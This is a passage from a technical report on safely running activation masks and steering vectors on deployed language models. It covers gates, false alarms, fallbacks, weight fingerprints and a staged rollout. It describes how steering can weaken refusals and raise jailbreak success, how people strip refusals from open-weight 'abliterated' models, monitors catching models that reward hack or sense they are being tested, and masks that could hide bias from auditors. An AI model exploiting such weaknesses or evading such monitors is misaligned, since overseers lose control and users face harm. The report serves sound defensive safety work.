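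Siu and colleagues found a related weakness in CAST's gate. The gate reduced side effects when they steered against hallucination, but it worked poorly for bias. The prompts in the bias test closely resembled the ordinary instructions used to calibrate the gate, so it fired too often. A gate's false-alarm rate on one topic is therefore weak evidence about its rate on another.

### Unrelated safety behaviour

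Several studies have found that interventions with a harmless purpose can weaken a model's refusals. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) used only harmless examples to build two steering vectors, one to make models more helpful and one to make them answer in JSON, a format for structured data. Both worked as intended, but each also made all three tested models more likely to comply with harmful requests and more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The JSON result is more worrying because few developers would think to test refusals after changing an output format.

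Xiong and colleagues found that steering had its largest effect on the first few words of a reply. Those words often determine whether the model refuses or answers. Any mask that changes how replies begin might therefore change whether the model refuses, even if the mask has nothing to do with safety.

A safety test that uses only plainly worded harmful requests can miss that a model has become easier to jailbreak. Goyal and Daumé studied steering that reduces needless refusals of harmless questions. The steered models kept their general abilities and still refused most plainly worded harmful requests, so they passed the first two levels of the test. They failed the third because jailbreaks worked substantially more often, even when the steering method's developers had explicitly tried to preserve refusals.

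The effect doesn't always make a model less safe. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added steering vectors during fine-tuning and removed them afterwards. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed, but refusals did. A vector for hallucination made the models refuse more harmful requests, perhaps because it offset damage from the fine-tuning data. A vector for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) had smaller effects, and in every model, scores rose on at least one of three safety benchmarks and fell on at least one other. Each result came from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise, but the disagreement between benchmarks is still a good reason to use more than one.

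Steering against one behavior can also change others. When Siu and colleagues steered against hallucination, Gemma's political answers moved to the left and Llama's to the right. A gate can reduce side effects but may not remove them. With CAST's gate, the steered Llama model still became more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

These studies all tested steering. The closest evidence about masks comes from the dialogue bias system, whose mask made Mistral more biased on jailbreak attempts. Any mask should therefore be tested on both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, with the mask on and off.

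If refusals do weaken, the intervention may be repairable. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that removing the part of a vector that affects refusal helped but did not fully restore safety. The study's steering vectors also made models refuse more harmless requests, so a developer has to check for both weakened and excessive refusals. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that the harmful and useful parts of a vector can be separated, although doing so reliably takes more than removing one known direction. The equivalent for a mask would be to find the masked units that support refusals and set their multipliers back to 1. None of these studies tested this, and it would work only if masking the remaining units were enough to suppress the unwanted behaviour.

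## Conditions for using a runtime mask on a deployed model

As of December 2026, no laboratory appears to have documented a runtime mask on a production model. Laboratories do describe monitors that read activations, but an adaptive mask also changes them. The conditions for using a mask safely must therefore come from test results and ordinary practice for running software.

### What laboratories have said about production use

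Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text. Its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason for using them is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so a monitor that sees only the model's text may miss more.

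Such tools are also useful before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes using one to audit Claude Opus 4.6. The audit revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although its text didn't mention this. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model exploits flaws in a task to score well without doing what the developer wanted. The company, which sells interpretability tools, suggests responding by pausing the run or repairing the task.

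None of these tools changes an activation. A monitor's mistake may cause a reviewer to waste time or overlook a harmful reply, whereas a mistake by a mask's gate may change the reply the user gets. Production monitors therefore show that a gate can run at scale, but not what happens when it controls a mask.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, describes five safeguards that frontier developers use: filtering of training data, post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release. Changing activations at run time is not among them. The best-known public example of changing activations is Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration that Anthropic briefly let people chat with in May 2024. It was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which Anthropic had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model kept mentioning the bridge. A laboratory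 could run a mask without disclosing it, so the lack of documentation is only weak evidence that nobody uses one.

### Control of the serving code

The operator has to control every server that runs the model, because anyone else who runs the weights can leave the mask out. People do remove safeguards from models they can download. *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 forum post by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counted over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. The word describes open-weight models whose refusals someone has removed. Some of these models have been downloaded millions of times.

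Controlling the servers also keeps activations and gradients away from attackers. Muhamed and colleagues argue that this makes attacks that disguise a request's activations less effective against a hosted model. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

To check this condition, the operator can list every place where the weights run, including partner clouds, batch jobs and backup servers. Each server should report which mask it has loaded. The operator can also send test requests for which the masked and unmasked models give known, different outputs. Sending these requests directly to each server is better than using the normal queue. If one of 40 servers has started without the mask and the queue assigns requests at random, the operator needs 119 test requests for a 95% chance of reaching that server.

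### What happens after a miss

The gate will miss some target inputs, so each miss must either do little harm or be caught by another safeguard. An operator may accept an occasional stereotyped reply if the alternative is many more of them, but a single detailed answer about a dangerous pathogen could do serious harm.

A second safeguard helps only if it catches hazardous requests that the first one misses. Suppose the gate misses 6% of hazardous requests, roughly the rate that DSG's biology score implies, and a separate classifier checks the model's replies. If the classifier catches 90% of the gate's misses, 0.6% of hazardous requests get through. But requests that are hard for the gate to detect may also be hard for the classifier. If it catches only half of the gate's misses, 3% get through, even if it catches 90% of hazardous requests overall. The operator should measure the second safeguard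 on requests that the first one missed.

Repeated attempts make this more important. If each attempt has an independent 0.6% chance of success, a user who makes ten attempts has about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once. At 3% per attempt, the chance is about 26%. Real attempts aren't independent, because users learn from each one, so the operator should also track attempts by account and restrict accounts that keep triggering the gate.

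A gate can miss far more requests when they differ from the examples used to build it. Kwon and colleagues built the Latent Guard gate from typical harmful and harmless examples, then tested it on two other sets of harmful prompts. Many of those prompts fell outside the region where the gate intervenes.

Unlearning could be a second safeguard, since DSG withstood fine-tuning best when the weights had already gone through RMU. But in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity material and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An unlearned model can still be a useful backup because its protection doesn't depend on the mask's gate firing.

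### False alarms on real traffic

When targets are rare, most firings can be wrong even if the false-alarm rate is low, so the operator has to measure that rate on the service's own traffic. The simplest way is to run the gate with the mask off and record when it fires.

When targets are rare, a gate's firing rate roughly limits its false-alarm rate, even before anyone has labelled any requests. If a gate fires on 0.3% of all requests, its false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.3%. Reviewers can then label a sample of the firings to estimate how many are wrong.

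An acceptable overall false-alarm rate can hide a serious problem for one group of users. Suppose 1% of requests come from biology students and the gate fires wrongly on 8% of them. This adds only 0.08 percentage points to the overall rate, but the mask would regularly inconvenience those students. The operator therefore needs to measure the rate separately for each major language, topic and type of customer.

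### A limit on strength

The serving software should reject any mask stronger than the operator has tested. Otherwise, a configuration error could set a strength that breaks the model. Two acceptable masks can also be too strong together. If each cuts the same neuron's activation to a quarter, the neuron keeps only a sixteenth of it.

To set the limit, the operator can force the gate on and increase the strength until replies get noticeably worse, then choose a milder setting. For example, if replies get worse when the multipliers fall below 0.1, the software might reject anything below 0.25. The limit must apply to the final multiplier, after all masks and gates have acted.

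The test should use written replies. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger activates, by steering 16 models with up to eight billion weights. They warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. When they steered with a direction from an earlier detection method, no single strength switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking at least one of them. A limit that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another in the same family.

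This warning applies to DSG's results. Muhamed and colleagues found that the method worked about equally well with clamping values from −100 to −500, but they judged this by multiple-choice scores. DSG also scored 7.78 on MT-Bench, a test of written conversation, compared with 7.36 for the unmodified model. But most MT-Bench questions aren't about biology, so the gate probably stayed off for nearly all of them. The score is therefore weak evidence of how good replies are when the clamp is on.

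### When the gate fails

A gate can crash, take too long or return an invalid score. The operator has to decide in advance what the service does in these cases, and the right default depends on the mask's purpose.

Without a working gate, the operator knows only how common target requests are. If one request in 1,000 is a target, refusing every request during an outage makes sense only if answering one target does more than 999 times as much harm as refusing one ordinary request. The ratio is unlikely to be that high for a bias mask, so the service should keep answering. It could be that high for a mask on dangerous biology, where the service should hold back requests that no other safeguard has cleared. Someone might also try to cause an outage on purpose to get at the hazardous knowledge.

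| Failure | Bias mask | Hazardous-knowledge mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gate times out before the reply | Answer with no mask or a mild fixed one | Send the request to a second classifier; refuse if that is unavailable too |
| Gate crashes during the reply | Keep the last strength until the reply ends | Stop the reply |
| Gate returns an invalid score | Treat as a failure of the gate | Treat as a failure of the gate |
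| Mask doesn't match the model's weights | Serve without the mask and alert staff | Take the server out of use |

Leaving the hazardous-knowledge mask on for everyone would be less drastic than refusing, but strong clamping without a gate reduced Gemma's general knowledge in the DSG experiments. An operator who wants an always-on mask as a fallback should test a milder one first.

The software has to check that the gate's score is valid before comparing it with the threshold. Standard computer arithmetic represents an undefined result as "not a number", and testing whether this value is greater than a threshold returns false. A broken gate can therefore give the same result as a working gate whose score doesn't exceed the threshold.

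On a test server, the operator can stop the gate's process, delay its output and feed it invalid numbers, checking each time that the service uses the right default. In live use, a sudden change in the firing rate may indicate a fault. A gate that normally fires 24 times an hour would almost never go an hour without firing by chance, but one that normally fires ten times a day often would, so a rarely used gate needs regular test requests.

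### Keeping the mask matched to the model

A mask is specific to one set of weights. If a developer reordered the neurons in a feed-forward layer, along with the matching rows and columns of its matrices, the model would behave the same, but a mask that lists neurons by number would act on the wrong ones. In a newly trained model, the developer can't infer a neuron's function from its number and has to search for the units again.

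The operator should store the mask with a fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from the whole file, and have the server refuse to load the mask if the deployed model's fingerprint differs. The record must also include the numerical format, the layers and units, the multipliers, the gate's settings, the version of the serving software and, for a mask on SAE features, the autoencoder used. A threshold doesn't carry over even between topics. When Muhamed and colleagues chose features from their descriptions alone, the best threshold was 60% of tokens for biology and 20% for cybersecurity, in the same model with the same autoencoder.

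Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, keeps the neurons in the same order but slightly changes their activations. Small changes can matter because a gate's threshold is usually far out in the tail of the scores on ordinary text. Suppose those scores follow a bell curve and the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If quantisation raises every score by 0.3 standard deviations, the rate rises to 0.26%. Lowering every score by the same amount makes false alarms rarer, but the gate then misses more targets.

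The effect of fine-tuning is harder to predict. Shone and Dunlap conclude from one case study that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired during pretraining. In the DSG experiments, fine-tuning hardly changed Gemma's hidden states. Muhamed and colleagues used an autoencoder from the base version of Gemma-2-2B, and its features still worked in the chat version. These results suggest that a list of units often remains useful after moderate fine-tuning.

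These results are weaker evidence that the whole mask will keep working. For the chat model, Muhamed and colleagues chose the features and set the threshold after chat training, so only the autoencoder had to carry over. The attempt to retrain hazardous knowledge was a more direct test, and DSG's protection gradually weakened during it even though the hidden states changed little.

A hidden state can change enough to affect the gate even when its similarity to the original is high. If it has a length of 100 before and after training, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, the two versions can differ by up to 14 along a single direction. That could be enough to switch off a feature with an activation of 10. The model may also have learned to answer through features that DSG doesn't clamp, so measuring similarity can't replace testing the mask again. The experiment covered only one small model trained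 on one narrow set of questions, and a general update could change more.

After any change to the weights, the operator can first compare the units' activations, the gate's scores and the length of the hidden state vector with their earlier values on fixed sets of target and ordinary inputs. Dalili and colleagues found that this length at the last token typically varied by only 2.5% to 7.3% around a layer's average in four models, so a 10% jump in the average would be a clear sign of trouble. Even if nothing looks wrong, the operator has to repeat the tests used before the first release, because the quick comparison could miss a change in written replies.

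Refitting a mask can require little compute and data. DSG needs only forward passes, and Muhamed and colleagues found that it performed consistently with 20% to 80% of the original data, keeping accuracy on hazardous biology below 40%. It became noticeably less effective only with less than 20% of the data.

### Who controls the mask, and who knows about it

Changing a mask could weaken a model's safeguards, so only a few authorised staff should be able to do it. A second person should approve every change, and the system should record who made it and why. An operator can check for unapproved changes by comparing the mask on each server with the last approved version.

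A useful log records the mask's version, the gate's score, the strength applied and any use of a fallback. Storing a two-byte score for each token takes only 100 MB a day at 100,000 daily replies of 500 tokens each. The privacy risk is more serious, because the log could show who asked about pathogens or politics. The operator can keep scores for all requests but store the text of only a small sample, for a limited time.

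Users should know that a mask exists, what it is for and how to report a mistake. For a hazardous-knowledge mask, they may also need a notice when it fires. With DSG, the model still chose answers, but its accuracy fell close to chance and it was wrong about 70% of the time. A student whose harmless question triggered such a mask could get a false answer that looks like any other. Replacing the reply with a short notice would prevent this. A hostile user could also learn from the notice that the mask had fired, so the notice needs to be combined with the limits on repeated attempts.

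Both research teams warn that their methods could suppress legitimate views. Nadeem and colleagues add that someone could use masking to hide bias rather than reveal it, and that their tests leave out many languages and groups. They recommend human oversight, continuous auditing and evaluations that reflect local culture. Muhamed and colleagues mention censorship and are particularly concerned about choosing features by keyword, since the keywords may be biased. They also caution that feature descriptions are not always reliable.

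A mask that suppresses a view is harder to notice than a refusal, because the masked reply looks normal. A mask can also give a false impression of the underlying model. An auditor who tests only the masked version of a chat model might find little bias, but the bias would return if the company used the same weights without the mask to sort job applications. Auditors therefore need results with the mask on and off.

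Reviewers can check whether the mask suppresses views by asking the model matched questions, such as one requesting the best argument for a policy and another requesting the best argument against it, and comparing the replies with and without the mask. If the mask makes one side's argument much shorter or vaguer, it is doing more than reducing prejudice. The reviewers should include people from the groups and language communities that the mask affects.

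### A staged release

Suppose an operator wants to add an adaptive mask against social stereotypes to a service that handles 100,000 requests a day. The mask has passed its pre-release tests, and the operator will accept a false-alarm rate of up to 0.2%. These limits are illustrative, and a real operator would set them based on the harm caused by misses and false alarms.

| Stage | Who gets the mask | Continue if | Stop if |
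|---|---|---|---|
| Log only, 7 days | Nobody; the gate only records its scores | The upper estimate of the false-alarm rate is below 0.2%, and at least 425 of 500 known targets trigger the gate | The gate delays more than 1% of requests by over 50 ms |
| Small share, 21 days | 5% of users, with another 5% as a comparison group | Biased replies fall by at least 5 points and unhelpful ones rise by less than 10, allowing for sampling error | A test request shows the wrong mask, gate errors exceed 0.1%, or hourly firings double |
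| Full use | Everyone | Weekly checks stay within the limits | Any rule from the previous stage applies, or more than 80 of 200 sampled firings are wrong |

In the first stage, the gate fires on 4,000 of 700,000 requests. Reviewers label 400 of these firings and find that 80, or 20%, are wrong. This suggests about 800 false alarms, or 0.11% of all requests. Sampling error means the rate could be as high as 0.14%, which is still low enough for the gate to pass.

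To check how many targets the gate misses, the operator sends it 500 varied requests known to be targets. The gate fires on 450 of them, which is enough to continue. Finding misses by labelling random requests would take too long. If the gate catches 90% of targets, it has missed only about 360 among the 696,000 requests that didn't trigger it, or roughly one in 2,000.

In the second stage, the operator assigns each user to one group, so that the mask doesn't come and go between a person's conversations. The gate runs for both groups but controls the mask in only one. Each group makes about 5,000 requests a day, which gives about 600 firings in 21 days. The operator compares only requests that triggered the gate, because the replies to all others are the same with or without the mask. Only the first firing in each conversation counts, because later turns depend on earlier replies. Suppose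 this leaves 400 requests in each group.

Reviewers who don't know which replies were generated with the mask judge 40% of replies biased without it and 25% with it, a reduction of 15 percentage points, give or take 6.4. Unhelpful replies rise from 20% to 22%, give or take 5.6 points, so the true rise could be as much as 7.6 points. Both results meet the conditions. If the operator had set a limit of 5 points on the rise in unhelpful replies, this test would have been too small to show that the mask met it.

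The hourly rule counts firings across all traffic, because the gate continues to score every request. The gate normally fires about 24 times an hour, so 48 firings in an hour would rarely happen by chance if traffic is steady. The weekly rule also allows for chance. At the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, about 60 of 200 sampled firings would be wrong, and more than 80 would be wrong in fewer than one week in a hundred.

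When a stop rule applies, the software should automatically reset all multipliers to 1 and clear the cached keys and values of open conversations. Staff can then investigate without leaving a faulty mask on.

A mask on hazardous knowledge needs a different procedure. The mask provides no protection during the log-only stage, so existing safeguards have to stay on until the operator has confirmed that it works. A stop rule should return the service to those safeguards rather than to an unprotected model. The operator also can't let a comparison group receive dangerous answers, so it must test whether the mask withholds them on an isolated server and can measure only false alarms and faults in the live stages.
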